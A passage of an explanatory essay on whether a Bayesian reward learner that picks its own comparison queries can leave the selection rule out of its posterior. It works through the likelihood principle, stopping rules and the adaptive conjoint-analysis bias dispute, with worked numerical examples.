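# Can a Bayesian reward learner ignore how its queries were chosen?

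## Learning a reward by asking questions

Reward learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from a machine, using evidence about that person's preferences. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Engineers then use that function as the goal for a robot or a language model. Demonstrations and corrections can supply the evidence, but a common source that is easy to collect is the comparison question, in which a person says which of two routes or two replies they prefer. Answering takes time, so designers often reduce the number of questions by letting the learner choose each one based on the answers it already has. This is adaptive query selection, a query being one question put to a person. The learner then draws its conclusions from answers to questions that its own earlier conclusions helped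 to choose. Whether that matters is a statistical problem with a simple answer in one case and a complicated answer in the rest.

### The reward, the prior and the answers

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, set out the usual version of the task for a robot. Every option x, say a path for the robot's arm, has a list of measured features φ(x). The reward is a weighted sum of them,

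r(x) = θ·φ(x),

and the weights θ are what the learner does not know. For an arm carrying a cup of coffee, the features might be the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. The linear form is less restrictive than it looks. In work on language models, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, φ can be the network's own internal representation of a prompt and a reply, a list of 4,096 numbers in one mid-sized model, with the reward again a weighted sum.

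A Bayesian learner starts from a prior p(θ), a probability for each possible set of weights before anyone has answered anything. After the person gives answer a to query q, Bayes' rule yields the posterior, the revised probabilities:

p(θ | q, a) ∝ P(a | q, θ) p(θ).

The factor P(a | q, θ) is the choice model: the assumed probability of each answer, given the reward and the query. Nearly all the work in this field uses the same one. For two options A and B,

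P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their rewards. The Boltzmann-rational model allows any number of options, and the person picks each one with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). With two options, this reduces to the formula above.

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the assumed chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 the chooser picks at random. If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the chooser picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and this rate approaches 100% as β grows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at some heuristic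 value.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probability of any answer in a comparison, so the data can only provide information about differences in reward. Doubling θ while halving β also leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a learner that estimates β needs something else to fix the scale, such as a limit on the length of θ.

Suppose a robot must carry coffee across a room where someone is sitting, and only speed and distance from that person matter. Route A scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance, and route B scores 1 and 2. The learner considers two candidate rewards, θ = (1, 0), which counts only speed, and θ = (0, 1), which counts only distance, and gives each a prior probability of one half. Under the speed reward, A scores 2 more than B, so with β = 1 a person asked to choose between the routes picks A with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Under the distance reward,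 A scores 1 less than B, so the probability of picking A is σ(−1) = 0.27.

The person picks A. The speed reward now has weight 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 and the distance reward 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.13. Dividing by their sum gives the speed reward a posterior probability of 77%. If the person had picked B, it would have dropped to 14%. B would have changed the probability more because it is an unlikely choice under the speed reward.

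How far an answer moves the posterior depends heavily on the β the learner assumes. For the same person choosing A, assuming β = 0.5 would have raised the probability of the speed reward only to 66%, while assuming β = 3 would have raised it to 95%. Ghosal and colleagues show that, in general, a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer rewards.

With more answers the learner keeps multiplying. After n queries q₁, …, qₙ and answers a₁, …, aₙ,

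p(θ | record) ∝ p(θ) × P(a₁ | q₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | qₙ, θ).

This product formula contains the queries and the answers. It has no term for why the learner asked those queries rather than others.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that selects its own queries needs a way to score them in advance. The standard score is expected information gain: the expected reduction in posterior uncertainty from asking a query, computed under the assumed model. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy H, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Computed directly, the score requires a fresh posterior for every possible answer to every possible query. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided this by rearranging it into entropies of the answer:

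gain(q) = H(answer, averaging over θ) − average over θ of H(answer, given θ).

The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's reward, because the person's answers are not fully consistent. A query scores well only when the first term is high and the second is low. This happens when each candidate reward makes one answer very likely, but that answer differs between rewards.

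The coffee example, with β = 1 and even odds on the two candidates, gives these values:

| Pair of routes | P(A), speed reward | P(A), distance reward | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty left if θ were known (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical routes | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A better by 3 on both features | 95% | 95% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| A faster by 2, nearer by 1 | 88% | 27% | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
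| A faster by 4, nearer by 4 | 98% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The top row shows why uncertainty about the answer is a bad guide by itself. Nobody can predict which of two identical routes a person will name, and we learn nothing from the answer. Bıyık and colleagues found this fault in volume removal, a popular earlier method that scores a query by how much probability it is expected to remove from the candidates. They proved that showing the person the same path several times gets the best possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best query tended to get stuck on a more useful one. Their example of a poor question is whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which splits the range of candidate speeds in half but which no one can answer.

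Late in learning, however, the remaining candidates are close together, and there may be no query for which they confidently predict different answers. With β = 1, the expected gain in nats is then roughly ½ p(1 − p) times the posterior variance of the reward difference, where p is the predicted chance of choosing A. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½. It also appears in the Fisher information, the classical measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter, which Liu and colleagues use to score comparisons. So an adaptive learner that began with stark trade-offs tends to move towards close calls, provided the two options still differ a good deal in their features.

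Researchers now use learners of this kind in work on robots and language models. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, chose pairs of robot-arm paths by expected information gain, in simulation and in a user study. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, had a language model write sixteen replies to each prompt. They then queried the pair for which predictions varied most across an ensemble of 100 reward models, used in place of a posterior. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched what a conventional pipeline achieved with 200,000.

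However, the choices in the DeepMind experiment came from a simulator that used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its reward scores into choices. The learner therefore had the right formula by construction, which isn't guaranteed when the choices come from real people.

### Why the selected questions look like a biased sample

Most of statistics begins with a sample that resembles the population of interest, but an adaptive learner deliberately collects one that does not. If nine in ten of the robot's future decisions are easy ones, where one route is both faster and safer, the learner will still ask almost entirely about trade-offs, because the easy comparisons score near zero. This would mislead anyone who read the log naively. The person might choose the faster route in about half of the questions, which looks like indifference to speed but only reflects that the learner selected questions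 whose answers it could not predict. The queries also depend on earlier answers, so if the person had answered the first question differently, the learner would have asked different questions afterwards.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, put the worry in precise form for machine learning generally. A training procedure usually looks for the parameters with the lowest average error on the labelled examples, and treats that average as an estimate of the error over the whole population. When the learner has picked the examples, the estimate is biased, and the parameters that minimise it need not approach the best ones for the population even as the data grow. Their remedy is to weight the examples, so that those which the selection rule was unlikely to pick count for more. (The selection rule is the procedure, possibly random, that maps the record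 so far to the next query.)

A reward learner that followed this advice would also put weights into its posterior, but the argument for weights does not automatically apply there, because the product formula contains no average over a population. Suppose two learners have the same prior and choice model and happen to end up with identical logs of queries and answers. One used a list of queries fixed the day before, while the other chose each query after seeing the previous answer. The first can clearly use the product formula. Can the second also compute its posterior as if its queries had been fixed in advance?

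### Three things that "ignore" could mean

This question concerns the likelihood, which is the probability of the record as a function of θ. Ignoring selection here means leaving the selection rule out of the likelihood and expecting the same posterior. Bayesians usually justify this by the likelihood principle, the claim that, given a model, the likelihood function of the observed data contains all the evidence about the model's parameters. People who say that a Bayesian may ignore how the data were chosen normally mean that the selection rule can be left out when computing a posterior *within* a model.

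Checking the model is a separate task, commonly done by simulating new records from the fitted model and seeing whether the real one looks unusual among them. The selection rule can matter a great deal for this check. Suppose the person chooses option A on the opening query with probability ½. After an A, the learner asks a query on which A has probability 0.95, and after a B, it asks one on which A has probability ½. The real record is A, then A. If the simulation keeps the two queries from the real record, a record with no A has a probability of 2.5% (½ × 0.05). If the learner chooses again after each simulated answer, that probability is 25% (½ × ½). The probability of the real record, ½ × 0.95, is the same either way, but the check also depends on records that did not occur, and simulating those correctly requires the selection rule. A log can also lack the questions on which the model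 would fail.

Another choice is what to estimate. If some θ gives the person's true answer probabilities, that θ is the natural target whichever queries the learner asks. If no θ does, the model is misspecified and the learner can only find a compromise, and one that suits the trade-offs in the log may suit the robot's everyday decisions badly. One then has to specify the target distribution, which is the set of situations the reward is for, with their frequencies. The concern that Farquhar and colleagues raise about populations applies fully here, so query selection can still matter even when the learner is right to leave it out of its likelihood.

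Expected information gain does not guard against this, because the learner computes it under the same assumed model. A wrong β distorts how the learner interprets each answer and, as Ghosal and colleagues observe, also changes which queries it picks. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), an early Bayesian treatment of choosing data by expected information, MacKay conceded that his criteria all assume a correct hypothesis space and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

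## Why the rule for choosing queries cancels from the posterior

A learner that chooses each query after seeing the previous answer can compute its posterior as if the queries had been fixed in advance. The proof is short, but each step relies on an assumption that can fail.

### The factorisation

Write hₜ for the record after t questions, meaning every query and every answer so far. Write s(qₜ | hₜ₋₁) for the selection rule, the probability that the learner asks qₜ given the record up to that point. A rule with no randomness gives one query probability 1 and the rest 0. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it, so for a person with reward weights θ every round of questioning contributes two factors:

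P(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, θ) × P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, qₜ, θ).

The learner has no access to θ except through the record, so the first factor is just s(qₜ | hₜ₋₁). Under the choice model an answer depends only on the person's reward and the question in front of them, so the second is P(aₜ | qₜ, θ). Collecting the factors over all n rounds gives

P(record | θ) = S × L(θ),

S = s(q₁) × s(q₂ | h₁) × … × s(qₙ | hₙ₋₁),

L(θ) = P(a₁ | q₁, θ) × … × P(aₙ | qₙ, θ).

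S is a number that doesn't depend on θ. Bayes' rule divides the weight of each candidate by the sum of the weights of all candidates, and S multiplies every one of them:

p(θ | record) = p(θ) S L(θ) / Σ p(θ′) S L(θ′) = p(θ) L(θ) / Σ p(θ′) L(θ′).

The right-hand side is the product formula for a fixed list of queries.

In the coffee example, the speed reward and the distance reward start with a probability of one half each, and the person picks route A from the first pair. Suppose the selection rule then flips a weighted coin that has a 0.9 probability of choosing a starker pair, and it does choose that pair, in which A is faster by 4 but nearer to the person by 4. The person picks A again. The speed reward has weight 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.39 and the distance reward 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.002, which makes the speed reward 99.4% probable. The 0.9 appears in both products, so removing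 it leaves that probability unchanged.

Expected information gain is an average over θ, but θ is absent from s because the learner averages over its own beliefs about θ, which depend only on the record. Two people with different rewards who had given identical answers would get the same next question.

The queries can still be correlated with the reward. People who care about speed tend to answer A first, so they often get a different second question from people who don't. Someone who saw only the queries could therefore make a fair guess at θ. All of that information comes from the first answer, which L(θ) already includes. A learner that also treated its second query as evidence would count the first answer twice.

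### What the derivation assumes

- The record is complete. Anything that influenced the choice of a query is either in the record or unrelated to θ. An engineer who knows that the user is always late, and steers the learner towards questions about speed for that reason, breaks this premise unless the learner takes that knowledge into account. Market researchers have argued over what it demands of adaptive questionnaires.
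- The likelihood includes every answer the person gave. Nobody has dropped answers after seeing them.
- The choice model is correct. Some θ gives the person's true answer probabilities, and earlier questions do not tire the person or change how they answer later ones. (If they do, a model in which answers depend on the history also works, and S still cancels.)
- The prior is sound. It expresses what the learner should believe before the first answer, and it does not depend on which queries the rule is going to pick.

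The cancellation requires fewer assumptions than this list contains. S drops out even when the choice model is badly wrong, because the selection rule still doesn't contain θ. It also drops out for any prior fixed in advance. The learner needs the correct model and the sound prior to be justified in treating the resulting posterior as a description of the person.

### Stopping rules and missing answers

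The learner also decides from the record when to stop, so the selection rule can include "stop" as an option alongside the queries. Statisticians have argued over this special case for decades. Suppose a person answers the same yes-or-no question twelve times, each time independently and with the same probability p of a yes. They say yes three times, the last on the twelfth question. One experimenter had planned to ask twelve times, while another had planned to stop at the third yes. The probability of the result is 220 p³(1 − p)⁹ under the first plan and 55 p³(1 − p)⁹ under the second. The constants cancel in Bayes' rule, so both plans give the same posterior. But a significance test of p = ½ against smaller values gives 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second, on opposite sides of the usual 5% threshold.

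Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping an experiment should not affect conclusions about the parameter. Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, quotes this principle from Berger and Wolpert, two of its main defenders. They found it unappealing that, if an experimenter died without recording the stopping rule, someone would have to guess it before analysing the data. Lindsey replies that the experimenter may not have recorded a prior either, and a Bayesian analysis needs one.

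His better argument is a counterexample. An experimenter reports three trials, one success and two failures. The statistician doesn't know that there was a fourth trial, which the experimenter would have reported only if it had succeeded. The report of three trials therefore means that the fourth failed. The correct likelihood is p(1 − p)³, but the statistician would use p(1 − p)². With a uniform prior, the correct posterior mean of p is 0.33 instead of 0.40. Lindsey points out that a rule of this kind depends on what happens after the supposed stopping point, and that putting the discarded trial back yields a usable likelihood. The counterexample therefore depends on an incomplete record, and the rule still cancels when the record is complete.

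Giordano (2026), in *A careful look at a commonly cited case of purported Bayesian p-hacking*, works out a more drastic case. An experimenter takes measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1 but reports them only if their average lands between 19.99 and 20.01. The analyst then has to divide the likelihood by the probability of landing there, which is high for θ near 20 and almost zero for θ = 0. After that correction, the data provide very little information about θ. Giordano also requires a stopping rule to be proper, meaning certain to stop eventually whatever θ is. If some values of θ could keep an experiment running forever, and analysts heard only about the experiments that ended, the fact that an experiment ended would be evidence about θ.

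Lindsey connects these conditions to Donald Rubin's 1976 work on missing data, which gives the most general way to see the result. In this view, the person has an answer ready for every query the learner could ask, but the log contains only a few of them and the rest are missing. Rubin asked when an analyst can omit from the likelihood the process that determines which values are missing. His main condition is that the chance of a value being missing depends only on observed values. He also required that any unknown parameters of the process be independent, in the prior, of the parameters of interest. If both conditions hold, the process is ignorable. An adaptive learner with a complete record meets both, since it chooses which answers to collect based on the ones it already has.

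Rubin's name for the main condition, "missing at random", is misleading here, because the condition allows an adaptive learner to choose deliberately which comparisons to skip. Smith and Sugden (1988) applied this kind of analysis to sample surveys and designed experiments together. They established when a model-based analysis can ignore the selection mechanism and gave examples of how to include the mechanism when it can't be ignored.

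### The likelihood principle and Birnbaum's proof

If two results have proportional likelihoods, a Bayesian with a given prior reaches the same posterior from either. The likelihood principle, which is meant to apply to statisticians of every school, holds that such results carry the same evidence about θ. The lecture notes *Principles for Statistical Inference* explain that principles of this form rule out methods that treat equivalent results differently, but do not specify how to carry out an inference.

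In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two others that many statisticians already accepted. Under the sufficiency principle, two outcomes carry the same evidence about θ if they share a summary that keeps all the information in the data about θ. Under the conditionality principle, if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that was run should matter.

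The proof can be illustrated with the twelve-question example by letting a fair coin decide whether the experimenter asks twelve times or stops at the third yes. Within this combined experiment, "fixed plan, three yeses in twelve" and "stopping plan, third yes on the twelfth" have proportional likelihoods. A summary can therefore merge them without losing information about p, so by sufficiency they carry the same evidence about p. By conditionality, each also carries the same evidence as it would if the experimenter had followed that plan without a coin toss. The two original results therefore carry the same evidence about p, and the same steps work for any pair of results with proportional likelihoods.

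Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that this proof is invalid. Conditionality requires the analyst to ignore the coin toss, while the sufficiency step includes it when assessing the evidence, and she holds that no single reading of "evidence" makes both steps true. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’, ‘evil demon’* (2015) describes Greg Gandenberger's response, which was a different proof. The dispute may not matter much, because several of the principle's supporters have treated it as an axiom that needs no proof. Birnbaum himself later gave up both conditionality and the likelihood principle. He had come to think that a concept of evidence should limit the probability of a seriously misleading interpretation, a requirement incompatible with the likelihood principle.

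The cancellation does not depend on this dispute, because it follows from Bayes' rule and the premises listed above without relying on Birnbaum. The dispute matters to someone who has not accepted Bayesian inference and wants to know whether they must ignore selection anyway. As the argument stands, they can reasonably reject that requirement.

MacKay relied on the principle in his 1992 paper, where he concluded that choosing the data cannot bias the inferences if they use all the data gathered, so a Bayesian has no such bias to correct. An experimenter may look at an input, here the query, before deciding whether to include it.

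MacKay offered three methods for choosing data that is informative about the parameters, about predictions in a region of interest, or about which of two models is right. He noted that measures based on Shannon information make the design independent of the tests and loss functions people later apply. But all three methods assume a correct hypothesis space, a weakness he conceded, and his answer about bias has the same limit. If none of the candidate rewards describes the person, a learner that correctly ignores its selection rule will still reach a wrong posterior.

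### A question repeated only after a yes

A small example shows what selection can bias and what it cannot. Ask someone a question to which they say yes with probability p. If they say yes, ask it again, and if they say no, stop. There are three possible records:

| Record | Share of yes answers | Probability if p = 0.5 | Probability averaged over a uniform prior | Posterior mean of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
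| Yes, yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Yes, no | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| No | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If p = 0.5, the share of yes answers averages ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 0.375, so the selection rule biases this natural estimate of p well below the true value.

The bias comes from averaging each person's share of yeses, which gives a single no as much weight as a pair of answers. If we ask 100 people, all with p = 0.5, on average 50 say yes and are asked again, and 25 of those say yes a second time. That makes 75 yeses in 150 answers, or half. The likelihood has one factor for each answer, so it weights the records correctly without reference to the rule.

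The posterior means in the last column use that likelihood with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. They would be the same if the questioner had fixed the number of questions in advance. If p = 0.5, however, they average ¼ × 3/4 + ¼ × 1/2 + ½ × 1/3 = 0.479, so the Bayesian estimate is biased too. The bias is larger when p is 0.1, where the posterior mean averages 0.35, and when p is 0.9, where it averages 0.69. This is mostly because one or two answers can't move the estimate far from the prior mean of 0.5. A fixed plan of two questions would give similar averages, 0.30 and 0.70. With that plan the average at p = 0.5 would be exactly 0.5, so the small error there comes from selection.

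In the other column of probabilities, p is itself uncertain. Weighted by these probabilities, the posterior means average ⅓ × 3/4 + ⅙ × 1/2 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/2, which is the prior mean. The posterior mean is too high on average when p is low and too low when p is high, but these errors cancel exactly when averaged over the prior. The share of yes answers averages only 0.417 over the same prior, so its errors do not cancel.

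Bias at a fixed θ is therefore different from calibration averaged over the prior. Calibration here means that if someone drew p uniformly at random many thousands of times, ran the procedure each time and kept only the runs with the answers "yes, yes", the average p among those runs would be 3/4. A different rule for choosing queries would change how many runs had those answers, but their average p would still be 3/4.

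Simulations show the same property when the length of an experiment depends on the data. de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, repeats a demonstration by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who compared the hypothesis that a normal mean is zero with the alternative that it came from a standard normal prior. He generated many experiments under each hypothesis and collected those that ended with roughly the same posterior odds. Among these, the ratio of experiments generated under one hypothesis to those generated under the other matched the odds. It still matched when he let each experiment run until the odds became decisive or the sample reached a maximum size. De Heide cautions that this check draws the parameter from the prior. Calibration under optional stopping usually fails in a stricter test that holds the parameter at one value.

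### Why no selection rule can shift the expected posterior

The agreement between the average posterior and the prior holds for every selection rule. Before asking anything, the learner gives each possible record a probability P(record), computed from its prior, its choice model and its own rule. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of its record undoes the division in Bayes' rule:

Σ P(record) × p(θ | record) = Σ P(record | θ) × p(θ) = p(θ).

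The last step holds because, for any given θ, the probabilities of all possible records add up to 1. The selection rule affects P(record | θ) but not this sum.

The same is true one question at a time. In the coffee example, the learner gives answer A to the first pair a probability of 57%, and that answer would raise the probability of the speed reward to 77%. Answer B has a probability of 43% and would lower it to 14%. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is still 50%. The starker pair would move the probability of the speed reward to 98% or 2% with equal chances, which also averages to 50%. No query changes the average of the possible posteriors, but a better query spreads them further apart, and expected information gain measures that spread.

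So a learner that chose its questions in order to conclude that the person cares about speed could not expect them to raise the probability it gives that conclusion. If it could foresee an increase, it should already have raised the probability. But this expectation is an average over the learner's own predictions. It matches the average result among actual people only if the choice model is correct and the prior matches how often different rewards occur among them.

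### The frequentist objection and the Bayesian reply

Frequentists judge a method by how often it would mislead if repeated many times with θ held fixed, so to them the cancellation looks like a defect. In *“Intentions” is the new code word for “error probabilities”* (2015), Mayo objects that the sampling distribution drops out under the likelihood principle, and error probabilities with it. A statistician who accepts the principle then loses the direct means of accounting for "biasing selection effects".

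The standard example is an experimenter who wants to reject the hypothesis that a normal mean is zero. She takes one measurement after another and stops as soon as the usual 5% test rejects it. Even if the mean is zero, she is certain to reject it eventually, so her true error rate is 100%. The Bayesian analyst computes the same posterior as if the sample size had been fixed in advance, which seems absurd to a frequentist.

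Giordano argues that the absurdity disappears once one looks at the posterior. The experiment eventually stops for every value of θ, so stopping is no evidence about θ. The rule only makes her collect more data when the mean is close to zero. Suppose she first gets her rejection after 10,000 measurements. Her average is then about 0.02, and with a standard normal prior the 95% posterior interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.04. The test has rejected zero, but the posterior correctly places the mean very close to it. The conflict arises because the departure from zero needed for a rejection shrinks as the sample grows, while the prior describes departures of a fixed size.

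A stronger form of the worry is that a Bayesian could design an experiment guaranteed to lower the probability of some chosen hypothesis. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld studied this problem in the 1990s, calling it reasoning to a foregone conclusion. Their paper *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning* (2022) reports an elementary result that gives sufficient conditions for avoiding it. The averaging argument shows why: if every possible posterior were below the prior, their average would be too, but that average has to equal the prior. The argument needs an ordinary prior, whose probabilities add up to 1 even over infinitely many cases. In related work, the three showed that foregone conclusions become possible when probabilities need not add up in this way.

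When there are only a few candidate rewards, the Bayesian can also offer a frequentist guarantee. Suppose the person's true reward is the distance reward and their answers follow the choice model. Then, whatever query the learner picks, the ratio of the speed reward's likelihood to the distance reward's has an expected value after the answer equal to its value before. Because this ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, it has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching 19. With even prior odds, the learner therefore has at most a 5.3% chance of ever becoming 95% sure of the speed reward, whatever rules it uses to select queries and decide when to stop. Lindsey mentions bounds of this sort that David Kerridge published in 1963, and objects that they require a finite number of models and so do not help with a continuous parameter such as a normal mean.

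Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also consider an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but has a different prior. In the repeated-question example, an onlooker who is sure that p = 0.5 expects the investigator's posterior mean to drop from 0.5 to 0.479, a shift she cannot foresee herself. He can't be certain it will drop, since two yeses would raise it to 3/4, but his forecast of her error is correct if his prior is accurate. He doesn't need to know her selection rule to draw his own conclusions from the record. A household that buys a robot is in a similar position because its members have one particular reward. The Bayesian guarantee covers the average over all the rewards in the prior, so the result for one household may be biased in a direction that someone who knew its members could have predicted.

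## The dispute over adaptive questionnaires and what the cancellation requires

Market researchers began choosing survey questions adaptively in the late 1970s, and in the 2000s they argued over whether this spoils the results. Their surveys use conjoint analysis, a method that breaks a product into features and estimates how much each feature adds to a person's liking for the product. These amounts play the same role as the reward weights θ.

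The dispute began when *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) criticised Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a widely used program from Sawtooth Software. ACA first asks people to rate how important each feature is to them. It then shows them pairs of products and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other, on a numerical scale. After each answer, it updates its estimates of the weights and picks a new pair of products that it predicts the person will like about equally, a rule called utility balance.

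People answer with a number instead of a choice, so each answer is a difference in value plus a random error. Ordinary least squares can then estimate the weights by finding those that minimize the total squared prediction error.

Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people with the same preferences, whose weights for the ten attributes of a laptop bag, including price, ran from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. Each person answered twenty adaptive questions, and the answers were correct on average. Least squares estimated the weight of 10 at 11.8 and the weight of 100 at 111.6.

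The smallest weight came out 18% too high and the largest only 12% too high. This uneven inflation can affect a pricing decision, which depends only on the ratios between weights. The price attribute, a $30 discount, had a true weight of 20 and an estimated weight of 23.6. The feature with a true weight of 100 was therefore worth $150 to these people (100/20 × $30), but its estimated value was $142. A company that could make the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

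### How early errors get into the estimates

A two-feature version of their proof shows where the bias comes from. Suppose a person values a handle at 3 and a pocket at 2. The first question asks how much more they value the handle than the pocket. The true difference is 1, but their answer is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, so they say 3 or −1. The second question asks for the value of whichever feature now looks less valuable, since that is the most balanced comparison left. For simplicity, assume that the second answer has no error.

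If the person answers 3, the pocket looks less valuable. The person values it at 2, and adding the first answer gives 5 for the handle. If the person answers −1, the handle looks less valuable. The person values it at 3, and subtracting the first answer gives 4 for the pocket. Averaged over the two cases, the estimates are 4 for the handle and 3 for the pocket, so both are too high by 1. A questioner who always asked about the pocket second would get either 5 or 1 for the handle, which averages to the correct value of 3.

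Hauser and Toubia prove that in the two-feature case this procedure biases both weights upward, the smaller one proportionally more. On average, the first answer gives the correct difference between the weights, so both shift by the same amount, which is a larger fraction of the smaller weight.

They explain the bias that arises with more features as a winner's curse. In an auction for something worth the same to everyone, the bidder who overestimated its value the most tends to win. Similarly, the pair with the smallest predicted difference tends to be one whose difference the program has underestimated. The person then reports a larger difference than predicted, and on balance least squares raises the weights as a result.

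Their simulations support this explanation. When they selected questions without regard to balance, the overall bias fell from 4.21 to 0.11. When they kept the adaptively chosen questions but drew new errors for the answers, the bias was no longer significant, so the bias came from the link between early errors and later questions. The bias also grew over roughly the first twenty questions before levelling off.

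The field evidence is weaker. In a survey about real laptop bags, 80 people answered sixteen questions chosen by ACA, and 88 answered sixteen from a fixed design. The adaptive questions produced weights that were 42% larger on average. The estimated value of a handle was $27.91 with the adaptive questions and $15.54 with the fixed ones, so a company considering a $20 handle would have reached opposite conclusions. But different people answered each version, and the differences for individual features ranged from −127% to +425%. Hauser and Toubia call this comparison only suggestive.

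### When people differ

A natural remedy is to use other respondents' answers too. Hierarchical Bayes, which many conjoint analysts use, treats each person's weights as a draw from a population. It estimates the population's mean and spread from everyone's answers and pulls each person's estimate towards the mean, an effect called shrinkage.

Hauser and Toubia argue that shrinkage does not remove the bias and can introduce a new one, because adaptive questions depend on people's real tastes as well as on their errors. Suppose half the population values the handle at 3 and the pocket at 1, the other half values them at 1 and 3, and nobody makes errors. The first answers, which give the handle's value minus the pocket's, are 2 and −2. Each person then gets a question about the feature they value less, and everyone answers 1. A single regression on all the answers, which assumes that everyone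 has the same weights, would estimate both features at 1, although the population average for each is 2.

In a simulation where people's weights varied, a single regression of this kind gave estimates 41% lower with adaptive questions than with a fixed design. When the two applied hierarchical Bayes to ACA questions in a similar simulation, the estimated population means were also significantly too low. So adaptive selection biased the estimates upward when they analysed each person separately and downward when they pooled people. They warn against hoping that these errors will cancel.

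### The reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that an analyst who follows the likelihood principle can ignore this problem once the data are collected. "Endogeneity" is the economists' term for the link between errors and questions. Their argument applies the cancellation from the previous section to surveys.

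As Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) summarise the argument in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, the error in an answer is independent of the question that prompted it, though later questions may depend on that error. Under this condition, known as weak exogeneity, estimates can be biased in a short questionnaire but still converge on the truth as data accumulate. The analyst must also account for the importance ratings people gave at the start, because ACA used them to choose the pairs.

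### Whether the two sides contradict each other

The dispute involves the method of estimation, the meaning of bias, and which answers the analysis should include. But switching from least squares to a Bayesian posterior would not by itself answer Hauser and Toubia. With normally distributed errors and a flat prior, the posterior mean equals the least-squares estimate, so it has the same bias for a person with given weights.

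The difference in meaning matters more. Consider the handle and the pocket again, with errors of 2 in the first answer and none in the second. Suppose three kinds of people are equally common, and a Bayesian uses this fact as the prior:

| True weights (handle, pocket) | Average least-squares estimate | Average posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| 7, 2 | 7, 2 | 6, 2 |
| 3, 6 | 3, 6 | 3, 5 |
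| **Population average:** 4.33, 3.33 | 4.67, 3.67 | 4.33, 3.33 |

For the person in the top row, the Bayesian makes the same error as least squares. Hauser and Toubia's main simulation tests for this kind of error, because all 1,000 simulated people have identical weights. But the Bayesian underestimates for the other two kinds of people, and its errors cancel over the population, whereas those of least squares do not.

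A Bayesian with an accurate prior also avoids the winner's curse in this average sense. Its prediction for each possible question is the expected answer given the record. It chooses a question using only that record, so the choice doesn't change the expected answer. Least-squares predictions lack this property because they make no allowance for error in the early answers.

The remaining difference is that, according to Danaf and colleagues, Hauser and Toubia left the importance ratings out of their estimation even though ACA had used them to select questions. This omission cannot explain the two-feature proof, in which the analyst uses every answer, but it can explain the trouble with shrinkage. In the population where everyone's second answer is 1, a person who first says 2 and then puts the pocket at 1 must value the handle at 3. A hierarchical model that includes both answers recovers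 everyone's weights and the correct averages. Without the first answers, the data contain only 1s, and shrinkage cannot restore the missing information.

The two sides' mathematical claims are compatible. Hauser and Toubia correctly describe how least squares behaves for a person with fixed weights, and Liu, Otter and Allenby correctly describe how to compute a posterior. The claim that shrinkage fails is too broad, because it holds only when answers are missing or the population model has the wrong form. The reply does not guarantee that each person's estimate is right on average.

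Hauser and Toubia did not object to adaptive questions in general. They also tested a method that asks people to choose between products and picks each question to narrow down the possible weights quickly. They found no significant difference in bias between this method and fixed questions, which is reassuring for reward learning because reward-learning queries usually ask for choices too. Toubia, Johnson and colleagues later presented another adaptive method in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*. It selects each gamble or delayed payment to make a person's choice as informative as possible.

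### What happens when the first answers are missing

Danaf and colleagues extended the argument to choices, in both surveys and recommender systems. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether adaptive choice surveys give correct estimates. Danaf and colleagues attribute the disagreement to which answers the analyst includes in the analysis.

Their likelihood factorises as in the previous section, with menus of options in place of queries. The factor for generating the menus cancels as long as the first menus did not depend on the person's preferences and the analyst keeps the whole history.

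Now suppose the analyst discards the first round but keeps the second. The probability of the second query has to be averaged over everything that could have happened in the first round:

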